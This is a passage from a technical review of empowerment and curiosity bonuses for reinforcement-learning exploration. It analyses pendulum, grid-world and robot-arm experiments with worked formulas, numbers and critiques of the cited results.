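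Schmidhuber's later designs reward improvement in the model instead of its error. One from 1991 rewards changes in the model's reliability, and one from 1995 rewards information gain. Under these designs, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring, because the agent has nothing more to learn from either. Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain bonus shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the true dynamics are among the possibilities the agent considers and that the data are sufficient to distinguish those possibilities. In the limit, the agent values states by the task reward alone. An empowerment bonus has no such guarantee, because the agent's control over its environment doesn't diminish as data accumulate.

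Information gain can still take a long time to fade. Suppose an agent in front of a random 200-pixel screen treats each pixel as a separate coin of unknown bias. Its first look gives 200 × 0.28, or about 56 bits, far more than the 1 bit from the unlabelled switch. The gain from another look falls below 1 bit only after about 140 looks. If the agent also models each of the 450 noisy cells in the grid separately, it has to repeat this process in every cell.

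For smooth dynamics with a suitable model, Caron and colleagues derive that the bonus shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures smoothness. With α = 2, halving this expression takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten.

The random pixels cancel out when empowerment is computed with the true probabilities. An agent that senses which cell it is in has 2 bits of one-step empowerment in the middle of either half of the grid.

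An agent has some control over noise that it can switch on. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already running from one that the agent turns on with a remote control. If one button on the remote produces a blank screen and another a random picture, the agent can choose between them, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The number of possible pictures does not matter, as long as none of them is blank. A lamp with a working switch would be just as attractive, because it also gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment.

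### Whether empowerment gives an agent a reason to learn

Researchers have disagreed about whether an agent that maximises empowerment would try to improve its model. Schmidhuber wrote that empowerment, unlike his 1995 method, "does not maximize information gain". He added that the inventors of empowerment assumed a good model was already available, or at least that the agent learned one before measuring its empowerment. He cited a personal communication from Polani, one of the inventors.

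The decomposition supports Schmidhuber here, because empowerment and information gain are separate terms, and one can be zero while the other is high. Empowerment subtracts the entropy that remains once the action is known, so the definition doesn't imply his other suggestion, that an empowerment agent might prefer actions that lead to random, high-entropy inputs. This can happen when empowerment is poorly estimated, though. The agent with sixteen levers and a random dial scored 4 bits after one pull of each lever because it mistook noise for control.

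Salge and colleagues, in their 2013 introduction, agree that uncertainty about the dynamics lowers computed empowerment. But they hypothesise that maximising it "could also lead to exploration and learning behaviour" if the agent also modelled how exploring or learning would change its model. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) present both positions in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* before testing both kinds of bonus. They summarise Salge and colleagues as speculating that an agent needs an accurate model to control what it senses, so maximising empowerment could drive it to improve the model. Their summary omits the condition that the agent must also model how exploring or learning would change its model, which the hypothesis depends on.

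The unlabelled switch shows why. In the basic controller that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent values an action by the average empowerment of the states it may lead to:

V(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Ê(s′; D), summed over the next states s′

Ê is the computed empowerment and D the data behind the agent's current model. Suppose the agent can either try the switch or wait. With its current model, it will have zero empowerment afterwards in both cases, so it has no reason to try the switch. Now let it take into account that each trial will add to its data:

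V(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Ê(s′; D + (s, a, s′))

Whatever the lamp does, the agent will then know the wiring and have 1 bit of empowerment. Waiting still leads to zero empowerment, so the agent tries the switch. The drive is the same in both formulas, but the second agent anticipates its own learning.

Even this agent is not curious in Schmidhuber's sense. If it could already reach a place with 2 bits of empowerment, it would go there and ignore the switch, since learning the wiring would give it only 1 bit. It would never toss the coin of unknown bias just to learn its bias. Salge and colleagues describe the contrast in their 2014 paper on agents that reshape their surroundings. Curiosity depends on how new information compares with what the agent has already learned, whereas empowerment depends only on the futures open to the agent from its current state. Empowerment can therefore still guide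 the agent when there is nothing new to learn.

The anticipating agent also needs a lot of computation, because it has to update its model and compute empowerment again for every action and every possible outcome. Later methods need less because they reward improvements in the empowerment estimate directly.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults learn causes, makes the much stronger claim that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. A simple case shows that "necessarily" is too strong. Suppose an agent thinks a pair of levers is equally likely to be working, with left for red and right for green, or broken, with each lever lighting the red or green lamp at random. Its averaged model gives each lever a 75% chance of producing its own colour, so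 estimated empowerment is 0.19 bits. If the agent learns the truth, the estimate becomes either 1 bit or 0. The average, 0.5 bits, is higher than before, but half the time the more accurate model lowers the estimate. Learning the truth does not change the agent's actual control over the lamps.

An agent that already has plenty of control can stay where it is and learn nothing, so more empowerment does not always improve the model.

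### A cue worth one bit

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, work through a case in which seeking information raises empowerment. Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent acts both to obtain the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about their hidden causes. In their example, an agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. It can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. Once it enters either arm it cannot leave, and every later action repeats the same observation.

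At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. The agent has three actions, but left and right both lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so they count as one. Going to the cue gives the agent 1 bit of information about where the cheese is. All three actions then have different and certain results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent enters an arm first, its empowerment falls to 0.

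So 1 bit of information adds about 0.58 bits of empowerment. Wilson and colleagues count the information gain from entering an arm as zero, because in their model both arms lead to the same hidden state, which behaves like a coin toss. But an agent that goes right and finds cheese learns where the cheese was. Entering the arm therefore gives the agent 1 bit of information about the location, the same as the cue does, but too late to use it.

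Wilson and colleagues conclude that an agent needs no separate empowerment objective, because reducing its uncertainty will make it more empowered anyway. Their example supports this only for information that the agent can still act on. The result also depends on what the agent observes. In the standard version of the maze, the agent also senses its position, so its three actions have distinct results and empowerment is at its maximum from the beginning. This is partly why they designed a smaller version.

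The maze doesn't show whether, conversely, maximising empowerment leads an agent to seek information. An empowerment maximiser would go to the cue even if it ignored everything it could learn there. With its original beliefs, it would still expect 1 bit of empowerment at the cue and 0 in either arm, so it would choose the cue just to avoid the traps. Letting the agent wait at the start would separate the two explanations, because only an agent that anticipated learning would then prefer the cue to waiting.

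## A pendulum that learns its own dynamics (2011)

In 2011, Jung and colleagues tested a method that takes less computation than having an agent anticipate its own learning. Their agent computes empowerment from a model it is still learning, and it raises the score of any action whose result the model cannot yet predict well. They give this adjustment as a formula, so we can also work out its effect in situations they didn't test.

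The agent controls a simulated pole with a motor at one end. The pole starts hanging straight down, and the motor is too weak to lift it upright directly. Its maximum torque of 5 newton-metres can hold the pole no more than about 31 degrees from the hanging position, so the agent has to swing the pole back and forth to build up speed. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chooses one of five torques, two in each direction and zero.

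Jung and colleagues first gave the agent the true dynamics. It always chose the torque that led to the state with the highest 3-step empowerment. This was enough to swing the pole up and keep it balanced, in nearly the same way as a controller optimised for that task. The agent then had to learn the dynamics while acting.

### A model that gives its own error bars

The agent learns with Gaussian process regression, a way of fitting a smooth function to data that also gives an error bar for every prediction. The method assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should agree, and its value falls as the inputs move apart. Jung and Stone (2010), in *Gaussian Processes for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with RMAX-like Exploration*, give the prediction for a new input x* as

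mean = kᵀ (K + σI)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ (K + σI)⁻¹ k

Here y is the list of observed outputs, k (without brackets) is the list of kernel values between x* and each observed input, K is the table of kernel values among the observed inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ is the assumed noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of past outputs. The variance starts at k(x*, x*), and every observation near x* lowers it.

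The variance depends directly on where the agent has collected data, but only indirectly on the outputs y observed there, through the kernel settings that the method fits to the data. If each state variable has its own setting, the fit can reveal that a variable is irrelevant. Jung and Stone demonstrate this in a square world where the action "right" always adds 0.01 to the horizontal position, whatever the height. After 20 transitions, the fit shows that height doesn't matter, so the Gaussian process can make confident predictions at heights the agent has never visited. A model that divides the square into cells and treats each separately is certain only about cells the agent has visited.

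The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity. Jung and colleagues train ten Gaussian processes, one for each combination of a state variable and a torque, to predict how much that variable will change in one step. For any torque, that torque's two processes together give a normal distribution over the next state, with covariance matrix Σ.

### Raising the score of uncertain actions

At each step, the agent goes through the following loop:

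1. For each of the five torques, it predicts the next state and takes the mean of the prediction.
2. From that predicted state, it uses the model to predict the outcomes of all 125 sequences of three torques, and computes the 3-step empowerment c.
3. It raises c according to how uncertain the prediction in step 1 was.
4. It applies the torque with the highest adjusted score and records what happens.
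5. After every 10 transitions, it retrains the model.

Strictly, step 2 should average the empowerment over all the states the torque might lead to. Jung and colleagues use only the mean state to save computation, and report that this did not change their results.

The adjustment in step 3 is

c̃ = c + (tr Σ − α) / (β − α) × (log N − c)

The trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the predicted angle and velocity. Its smallest and largest possible values, α and β, depend on the fitted kernels (this β is not the bonus weight from earlier). N is the number of action sequences, so log N is the highest possible empowerment. The fraction runs from 0 for a fully understood action, which keeps its computed score, to 1 for a completely unfamiliar one, which gets log N.

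With 125 sequences, the maximum is 4.83 nats. Suppose one torque has a score of 2.0 and half the maximum uncertainty. Its adjusted score is 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.83 = 3.41, which is higher than a well-understood torque's score of 3.0. The same is true for any uncertainty above about 35% of the maximum.

This principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, is common in reinforcement learning. The agent assumes that an unfamiliar action is the best possible, so it tries the action and either benefits or lowers the action's score. This addresses the problem of underrated states staying underrated. An untried pair of levers would get the maximum score instead of zero, so the agent would pull them.

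The maximum log N controls how much the agent explores, since the rule has no separate setting for this. Log N grows with the horizon. For five-step sequences of the same torques it is 8.05 nats, so an action with a score of 2.0 and a tenth of the maximum uncertainty rises to 2.60, compared with 2.28 for three-step sequences. Lengthening the horizon to let the agent look further ahead therefore also makes it more willing to take uncertain actions.

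The trace also adds the variances of the angle and the velocity, which have different units. Velocity ranges from −10 to 10 radians per second and the angle only from −π to π, so uncertainty about velocity may well account for most of the total. Jung and Stone avoid this in their own method by rescaling each variance to lie between 0 and 1 and taking the larger.

A more serious limitation is that the adjustment covers only the next step. Suppose a familiar torque reliably takes the pole to the edge of a region where the agent has no data. The model may greatly underestimate empowerment there, and the adjustment doesn't correct this, because the step to the edge is easy to predict. The agent also doesn't plan routes to unfamiliar regions several steps away. This matters little on a pendulum, because the dynamics are smooth and a model that predicts well in one place usually predicts fairly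 well nearby. It would matter more in a building full of closed doors, where a model that predicts well in one room may predict poorly in the next.

### The comparison with RMAX

Jung and colleagues compared their agent with RMAX, a standard algorithm that also learns a model and explores optimistically. In the original version (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent starts with a model in which every action in every state returns the largest possible reward, then corrects the model from experience. For the pendulum, Jung and colleagues divided the states into a grid and treated unvisited cells as more attractive than the goal.

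RMAX received an explicit task. Each step carried a penalty of 1, or close to zero if the pole was almost upright and almost still. The empowerment agent did not receive these penalties. An episode lasted 500 steps, or 100 simulated seconds, after which the pole went back to hanging down.

| Agent | Episodes until behaviour was steady | The same in transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment with Gaussian processes | 3 | 1,500 |
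| RMAX, grid of 25 | 23 | 11,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 50 | 60 | 30,000 |
| RMAX, grid of 75 | 117 | 58,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 100 | 165 | 82,500 |

The empowerment agent first reached the goal region after about 250 transitions, halfway through its first episode. RMAX needed more than ten times as many, even with the coarsest grid. Its times are about what one would expect from an agent that tries every torque in every cell. If a grid of 100 means 100 divisions of each variable, there are 10,000 cells and 50,000 combinations to test.

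Jung and colleagues describe the empowerment agent's final performance as somewhat worse than RMAX's, "about 56 versus 78". The steady-state totals in their plot are all negative, from −53.2 to −78.3, and a total closer to zero is better. The 78 must therefore be empowerment's and the 56 RMAX's. Nearly every point lost is a step spent away from the goal, so the empowerment agent spent about 16 seconds of each episode away from it and RMAX about 11.

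RMAX therefore learned a better solution, but much later. Suppose its penalty was the full 500 in each of its 23 learning episodes on the coarsest grid, while the empowerment agent's was 78 from the start. RMAX would be about 9,700 behind and, gaining 22 per episode, would need roughly 440 more episodes to catch up. This is close to the worst case for RMAX, but it shows why a slightly worse solution can be preferable if it is available early.

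### What made the agent fast

The two agents differed in their objective, their model and their measure of uncertainty, so we cannot attribute the speed to empowerment from this comparison. Jung and colleagues gave RMAX a grid because it had to learn the cost function as well as the dynamics, and the cost is 1 almost everywhere. A Gaussian process trained only on costs of 1 would soon predict, with high confidence, that the cost is 1 in every state, and RMAX would have no reason to look for the goal. This problem concerns only the costs, so it doesn't explain why RMAX could not have learned the dynamics with a Gaussian process.

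The earlier paper by Jung and Stone suggests how much difference that would have made. They combined RMAX with Gaussian processes on a nearly identical pendulum, with the same five torques, time step and episode length. Their agent also learned very quickly and came close to optimal behaviour, and its learning curves cover only 20 episodes. The reward made its task easier, because the agent knew the reward function in advance and the reward changed gradually with the pole's angle instead of jumping near the goal.

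Jung and Stone also ran a version without any bonus for uncertainty, and it did almost as well. They attribute this to how well Gaussian processes generalise. In another of their tasks, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the learned value function already resembled the true one after 120 transitions. In systems with smooth dynamics like these, an agent can learn the dynamics from whatever data it collects, with little deliberate exploration. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014) later proved that RMAX with Gaussian processes is sample efficient, which means there is a limit on how many steps the agent wastes. Jung and colleagues offer no such guarantee for their empowerment rule.

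So the Gaussian processes probably account for much of the gap between 3 episodes and 165. Jung and colleagues don't report results for an empowerment agent with a grid model, or for one without the uncertainty adjustment, either of which would have helped to show how much.

Empowerment did supply the goal. The agent balanced the pole without having to find the small region where the cost drops, which is an advantage when rewards are sparse. But this works only because the upright position is both the target and a state with high empowerment. If the target were a slanted position, RMAX could still find it by searching the grid, while the empowerment agent would keep balancing the pole upright. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a slanted target unnatural unless someone specifies it. They describe their tasks as a kind of survival problem in which the agent has to avoid states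 where it can no longer do anything.

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation* (2020) cites several other control systems in which an agent that maximises empowerment ends up at an unstable equilibrium, a position like the upright pole that the system leaves at the slightest push. Engineers often want a controller to hold a machine in such a position. These results support empowerment as an objective for balancing tasks, but they provide little evidence about exploration in other tasks.

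Even on a pendulum, the match depends on the assumed strength of the motor. In *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) showed that it also depends on the length of the time steps in the empowerment calculation. Depending on the combination, the pole came to rest upright, kept swinging, or never left the bottom. For every motor strength they tried, the pole reached the top with at least one time-step length, so the failures came from the empowerment scores and not from the pendulum itself.

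The 2011 learning agent used the same horizon and other parameters as the agent with the true dynamics. Jung and colleagues had chosen these settings by trial and error, so the learning agent did not have to find them. Although it started without a model of the pendulum, its designers had already used one to make sure that empowerment would lead to the desired state.

### If the noise never shrinks

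The simulated pendulum is deterministic, so all of the agent's uncertainty about it is epistemic and fades with experience. In a noisy environment, the effect of the adjustment depends on which variance goes into Σ. It could be the variance in Jung and Stone's formula, which measures uncertainty about an action's average effect and shrinks as data accumulate, or the variance of the next outcome, which also includes the noise and so can never fall below the noise variance.

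The table shows the adjusted score after repeated trials in the same state, for an example with a single state variable and an action whose computed score stays at 2.0 nats. The initial variance of the average effect and the noise variance are both 1, α is zero, and β is the variance before any data.

| Trials | Score using the variance of the average effect | Score using the variance of the next outcome |
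|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 4.12 |
| 9 | 2.28 | 3.56 |
| 99 | 2.03 | 3.43 |

With the first variance, the score returns to 2.0 and the agent moves on to a well-understood action that scores 3.0. With the second, the score never falls below 3.41, so the agent keeps choosing the noisy action no matter how often it has tried it. This is the noisy-television problem again. The problem remains even though noise also lowers the computed score, because the adjustment adds the most where that score is lowest. At half the maximum uncertainty, an action with no effect would still score 2.41.

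Setting α to the noise variance would remove the permanent bonus in this example. But if actions with different noise levels shared one α, the noisier ones would keep part of their bonus. Jung and colleagues say only that α and β depend on the fitted settings of the Gaussian processes. A safer rule would base the adjustment on epistemic uncertainty alone, as information gain does.

Noise that varies from place to place causes a different error. A standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise everywhere, so it would estimate a level between those of the noisy and quiet regions. The agent would then overestimate its control where the noise is strong and underestimate it where the noise is weak. The adjustment would correct neither error, because more data would not increase the model's uncertainty.

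### Which limits later work removed

The experiment tested one machine, a pendulum with two state variables. Jung and colleagues used only the true dynamics to balance their simulated bicycle and gymnast robot, and one of the robot's three actions was a ready-made balancing controller.

Computation was a major obstacle. For each score, the algorithm drew 200 random outcomes for each of the 125 sequences and evaluated each outcome's probability under every sequence, for a total of about 3 million evaluations. The agent needed five scores for every decision. With five-step sequences, one score would take almost 2 billion evaluations. The number of actions had to be small and finite, so Jung and colleagues listed continuous controls as an open problem.

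Salge and colleagues removed this restriction a year later. Near the current state, they treat the outcome as a linear function of the actions plus normally distributed noise. Empowerment can then be computed with a short matrix calculation, and the actions can take any value within a limit on their overall strength. Mapping the pendulum's empowerment took less than a second, while the sampling method took days when it looked more than two steps ahead. However, the linear approximation can fail badly at abrupt events such as collisions.

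Their faster method is also sensitive to the choice of data. In one test, they estimated the linear function from 625 simulated action sequences per state instead of deriving it from the equations of motion. When the torques were evenly spaced, the map closely resembled the exact one. With the same number of randomly chosen torques, the map was so noisy that the pole left the bottom but usually failed to settle at the top. An agent that is still exploring can seldom collect evenly spaced data.

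Later variational methods, such as Mohamed and Rezende's, which works from images, removed the need to describe the state with a handful of variables. But Mohamed and Rezende's method lacks the error bars that Jung and colleagues' adjustment relies on, so an agent that uses it needs another way to tell an unfamiliar state from one with low empowerment.

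## First tests with sparse rewards: grid worlds and a robot arm (2018 to 2021)

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups tried empowerment as a bonus for agents that learn with neural networks. None of these agents had error bars like the 2011 pendulum agent's. Some used curiosity to collect the data that the empowerment estimate needed, while others computed the bonus from whatever the networks had learned so far. Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, reported that an empowerment bonus significantly improved a standard agent's score on Montezuma's Revenge.

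### Curiosity first, empowerment second

Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, split the work into two stages. Their agent moved through three connected rooms in a simulated space of 40 by 40 units, in episodes of ten steps and with no task reward. They estimated empowerment from a transition model f that predicts a single next position for each action:

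Ê(s) = average distance between f(s, a) and the mean prediction, over random actions a − distance between f(s, π(s)) and the real next position

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses. The first term is large if different actions lead to widely separated places. The second subtracts the model's error for the action the agent takes. The rooms contain no randomness, so this error is entirely epistemic and lowers the estimate in places the agent doesn't know yet. Magrans de Abril and Kanai therefore trained the model with a curiosity reward before using it to compute empowerment.

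The curiosity reward was also a difference between two prediction errors. One network predicted the next position from the current position and action, and the other also received the agent's next action. Because the agent chooses that action after observing the next position, the action contains information about it. The reward was the first network's error minus α times the second's, so it was highest where the first network's error was large and the second's was small.

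The curious agent did not always explore better than a random one. When each episode started in a random place and half of the agent's actions were random, its model's error was 0.87 with α = 7, compared with 0.67 for purely random actions. With 90% random actions and the same α, the error was 0.55. Curiosity helped more when every episode started in the bottom room. The random agent then reached the top room an average of only 145 times in 150,000 episodes, far less often than any curious agent.

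Magrans de Abril and Kanai then kept the best model fixed and trained a second agent on the empowerment estimate. The second agent moved to the doorways, where it had the most options, so the estimate ranked positions sensibly once an agent had explored using another drive.

### One predictor that knows the action and one that doesn't

Massari and colleagues, including Kanai, applied the difference between two predictors to empowerment itself, to test the disputed idea that maximising empowerment drives an agent to improve its model. One network, the transition model, predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The other, the marginal model, predicts it from the current observation alone. The bonus is the marginal model's loss minus the transition model's loss. It is large when knowing the action makes the next observation much easier to predict, which means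 the agent's actions strongly influence that observation.

Suppose for now that each loss is simply −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If both networks are correct, the bonus averages out to the mutual information between action and next state. If they are not, their errors enter with opposite signs:

average bonus = I(A; S′ | s) + D( p(s′ | s) ‖ q(s′ | s) ) − Σ p(a) · D( p(s′ | s, a) ‖ q(s′ | s, a) )

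The first divergence is the error of the marginal model, and the second is the average error of the transition model. The bonus is too high when the marginal model learns more slowly than the transition model, and too low when it learns faster. The earlier example with pairs of levers shows how large the effect can be.

| Levers | Marginal model | Transition model | True control (bits) | Average bonus (bits) |
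|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Working | Correct | Untrained, gives both colours 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Working | Gives red 80% | Correct | 1 | 1.32 |
| Broken | Gives red 80% | Correct | 0 | 0.32 |
| Broken | Correct | Gives each lever its own colour 80% of the time | 0 | −0.32 |

The variational bound from an inverse model, averaged over fresh transitions, can be too low but not too high, whereas the difference between two predictors can err in either direction. Computing the marginal as the mixture of the transition model's predictions would be safer because it would keep the two consistent, but it requires a prediction for every action.

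Either network may learn more slowly. The transition model has to learn the effect of each action separately, so it has less data for each prediction. The marginal model can use every transition but, like an inverse model, it goes out of date when the policy changes. If an agent that has always turned left starts turning right, the marginal model will assign too low a probability to the resulting states, and the bonus will rise for a while even if the agent has no more control than before. In unfamiliar places, the bonus can therefore reward or penalize novelty, depending on which network is slower to learn.

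### The link to empowerment

The networks that Massari and colleagues used do more than predict. Each compresses its input x into a code Z and predicts the next observation from the code. Its loss adds a penalty for the information that the code carries about the input:

loss = average of [ −log p(s′ | Z) ] + D( q(Z | x) ‖ p(Z) )

For the marginal model x is the observation s, and for the transition model it is the observation and the action. To connect the difference in losses with empowerment, Massari and colleagues assume that

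1. the codes of the two networks can count as the same variable Z;
2. the difference between the losses is close to the difference between the ideal quantities that the losses approximate, which should hold if both networks are about equally far from their ideals;
3. an agent that maximises the information between its action and the code also maximises the information between its action and the next observation, which should hold if the code is too small to store anything useless.

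The second assumption fails if one network learns faster than the other. When all three assumptions hold, Massari and colleagues find that the bonus is approximately α · I(Z; A | S), where α is the weight of the penalty.

However, the derivation seems to have a sign error. It equates the loss with I(Z; S′) − α · I(Z; x), which goes up as predictions improve, whereas the loss goes down. With the sign corrected, the result is −α · I(Z; A | S), and the agent would prefer states where the code contains less information about its action. This happens because the first assumption gives both networks the same code, so knowing the action can't improve the prediction, and only the penalty for storing the action is left. In practice the codes differ, so the bonus is the improvement in prediction minus the extra penalty.

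At the working levers, the marginal model has a loss of 1 bit because it can't predict which lamp will light. The transition model can predict the lamp perfectly, but only if its code stores which lever the agent pulled, which adds a penalty of at least 1 bit. The penalty cancels the gain in prediction, so the bonus is at most zero even though the agent has full control.

The result is different when one action changes many things. Suppose turning left or right determines ten details of the agent's view, and the networks predict each detail separately. The marginal model's loss is 10 bits, while the transition model can store the turn in about 1 bit and predict all ten details from it. The bonus is therefore about 9 bits, although the choice gives the agent only 1 bit of control. This suggests that the bonus partly measures how much of the view an action changes. Opening a door onto an unseen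 room changes much of the view, which may be useful for exploration, but empowerment does not measure the amount of change.

### Three grid worlds

Massari and colleagues tested the bonus in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees a seven-by-seven square of tiles, mostly in front of it. They mention four grid worlds in the abstract but describe only three. In each, the agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that.

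- In MultiRoom, the agent has to pass through two closed but unlocked doors to a goal in the third of three tiny rooms.
- In DoorKey, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door, and walk to a goal in the second room.
- In KeyCorridor, it has to open a door to find a key, use the key on another door at the far end of a short corridor, and pick up the ball behind it.

Massari and colleagues compared three agents, each with ten training runs per task. The baseline was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the reward to come. The empowerment agent was the same algorithm with the two-predictor bonus. The curiosity agent replaced the two predictors with a single network that compressed and reconstructed the current observation, and its bonus was that network's loss. Unfamiliar observations are harder to compress, so this bonus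 rewards novelty. It came from Klissarov and colleagues (2019), who used only the part of the loss that penalizes differences between what the network infers from an observation and its default expectation. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes that part as a measure of surprise. Massari and colleagues used the whole loss because it worked better.

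A run counted as successful once the average reward over the last eight episodes reached 1. The table gives the mean number of frames (single time steps) this took, in millions, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Baseline | Curiosity agent | Empowerment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 (4.3) | 0.33 (0.08) | 0.67 (0.24) |
| DoorKey | 2.8 (2.6) | 1.2 (0.5) | 2.7 (2.9) |
| KeyCorridor | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.21 (0.04) |

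The clearest result came from MultiRoom, where the empowerment agent was ten times as fast as the baseline and the curiosity agent was twenty times as fast. All three pairwise differences were significant (p < 0.001). The real gap to the baseline was probably larger, because Massari and colleagues recorded runs that never succeeded as ten million frames, and the baseline's mean and spread would fit about six such runs out of ten.

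In DoorKey, no difference was significant. The baseline and the empowerment agent failed only in the third run, and the curiosity agent took about 2.5 million frames in that run, much longer than in its others. Massari and colleagues repeated the significance tests without that run. The curiosity agent was then significantly faster than the baseline (p = 0.021) and the empowerment agent (p = 0.024), but the empowerment agent still did not differ significantly from the baseline (p = 0.27). Removing the run brings their means down to about 1.9 and 2.0 million frames. Leaving out a failure is hard to justify in a test of exploration, since the bonus is meant to prevent failures to find the reward. Empowerment shows no significant benefit here with or without the third run.

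In KeyCorridor, the empowerment agent was faster than the curiosity agent (p = 0.001) and the baseline (p = 0.041). The result against the baseline is weak because Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the plots. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The baseline solved this task in 250,000 frames, so chance behaviour must have found the reward fairly often, and a bonus could not help much.

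They also tuned the agents by hand for each task before the ten runs, so each result is for a bonus fitted to its task. The empowerment bonus had a weight of 0.0001 in MultiRoom and DoorKey but only 0.0000125 in KeyCorridor, an eighth of the curiosity agent's weight there. In DoorKey, the empowerment agent's predictors had 32 hidden units, compared with 512 for the curiosity agent. Tuning a bonus this way on a new sparse-reward task is possible only if some attempts already find the reward.

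Massari and colleagues call their results preliminary. The MultiRoom experiment shows that a two-predictor bonus can help an agent find a reward it would otherwise often miss, but it doesn't establish that control was the reason, because they never compared the bonus with the agent's actual empowerment, which is easy to calculate in worlds this small.

A MiniGrid agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, open or close a door, and "done", which changes nothing. If the agent faces empty floor, it can produce four outcomes, including no change, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. The value is the same if it faces a closed door or a key on the floor. It rises to 2.32 bits (five outcomes) if the agent carries the key and faces empty floor, or if it faces an open door that it can enter or close. True one-step empowerment would therefore reward the agent for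 picking up the key and opening doors, but not for going through them. An agent that maximised only empowerment could stop in front of the first open door. A faster route to the goal in the third room suggests that something else contributed, such as the task reward, errors in the predictors, or the bonus for changing the view.

### A robot arm that has to touch something first

In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied empowerment to simulated robot arms instead of grid worlds. They expected it to suit manipulation because a robot should usually affect objects in predictable ways. Knocking a box off the table earns a high novelty reward because it leads to new states, but pushing or lifting the box gives the robot more control over it.

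Their estimate looks only one step ahead and measures the effective empowerment of the robot's current policy. It also leaves out the robot's own body:

Ê(s) = I(A; S′ₒ | s)

S′ₒ is the next state of the object alone (its position and movement). Without this restriction, the robot could get the bonus by waving its arm. The restriction also builds in the knowledge that the object matters, which an agent in an unknown environment would have to discover.

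Dai and colleagues used different estimators for their two robots. For the PR2, whose simulated state has 38 dimensions, they trained an inverse model and used the variational bound. For the Fetch, whose state has 25 dimensions, they trained a network T to distinguish real combinations of state, action and outcome from false ones, in which another action sampled from the policy replaces the real one. Real and false combinations look alike when the robot isn't touching the object, because any action would have left the object where it was, but when the robot is pushing the object, only the real action fits the outcome. A perfectly trained T gives the logarithm of how much more likely a combination is to be real than false, and the average of this value over real transitions is the mutual information.

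An imperfect T can be too high or too low. In a test on artificial data with known mutual information, the variational bound was more accurate than the method used on the Fetch. With four-dimensional variables and an average true value of 1.16, the bound's typical error was 0.16 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.54 for the other method. Dai and colleagues still chose the less accurate method for the Fetch because the robot performed better with it. Better task performance evidently does not require the estimator that is more accurate on simple data.

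The main difficulty was collecting useful data. An arm that moves at random spends most of its time in empty space, where its actions don't affect the object. Nearly all the early data therefore come from states with zero empowerment, and the estimator learns little about the states where the robot has control. This is a case of missed control, and a robot that follows the estimate is unlikely to correct it.

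So Dai and colleagues started with a novelty reward, the error of a network that predicts the object's next state. They took it from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a widely used curiosity method. While the object sits still, its next state is easy to predict and the error is low. When the robot starts bumping into the object, the error rises. The combined bonus is

b = w · (novelty reward) + (1 − w) · (empowerment estimate)

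w = 0.5 × (1 − tanh(200 × (e − 0.12)))

where e is the current prediction error, averaged over all the simulations running in parallel. The constant 200 makes the change abrupt. At an error of 0.11, novelty has 98% of the weight. At 0.12, the two are equal, and at 0.13, empowerment has 98%.

Empowerment therefore takes over when the prediction error becomes large, because a large error means the robot is touching the object. The rule doesn't check whether the empowerment estimate has become accurate. If the network later learned to predict the object well enough that the error fell below 0.11, novelty would take over again, even for a robot that already controlled the object. The threshold of 0.12 depends on the units and the objects, so someone has to set it for each new robot.

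The robots had to lift an object and received no reward until they held it above a threshold height, after which the reward grew with height. The Fetch lifted a box, a cylinder and a sphere, and the PR2 lifted a box. Dai and colleagues compared the combined bonus with three baselines: the learning algorithm without any bonus (on the Fetch only), ICM alone, and Disagreement, which rewards the robot when the predictions of five networks differ. ICM and Disagreement used the same division between robot and object as the combined bonus. Each Fetch result is an average over ten runs, and each PR2 result is an average over eight.

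Without a bonus, the Fetch robot earned almost no reward. In all four tasks, the combined bonus led to higher lifting rewards sooner than the other methods, though the PR2 results varied more between runs. Its advantage was small for the box and much larger for the cylinder and the sphere, which roll away if the robot disturbs them. Robots trained with ICM knocked the cylinder over before picking it up, and only robots trained with the combined bonus learned to take it from above.

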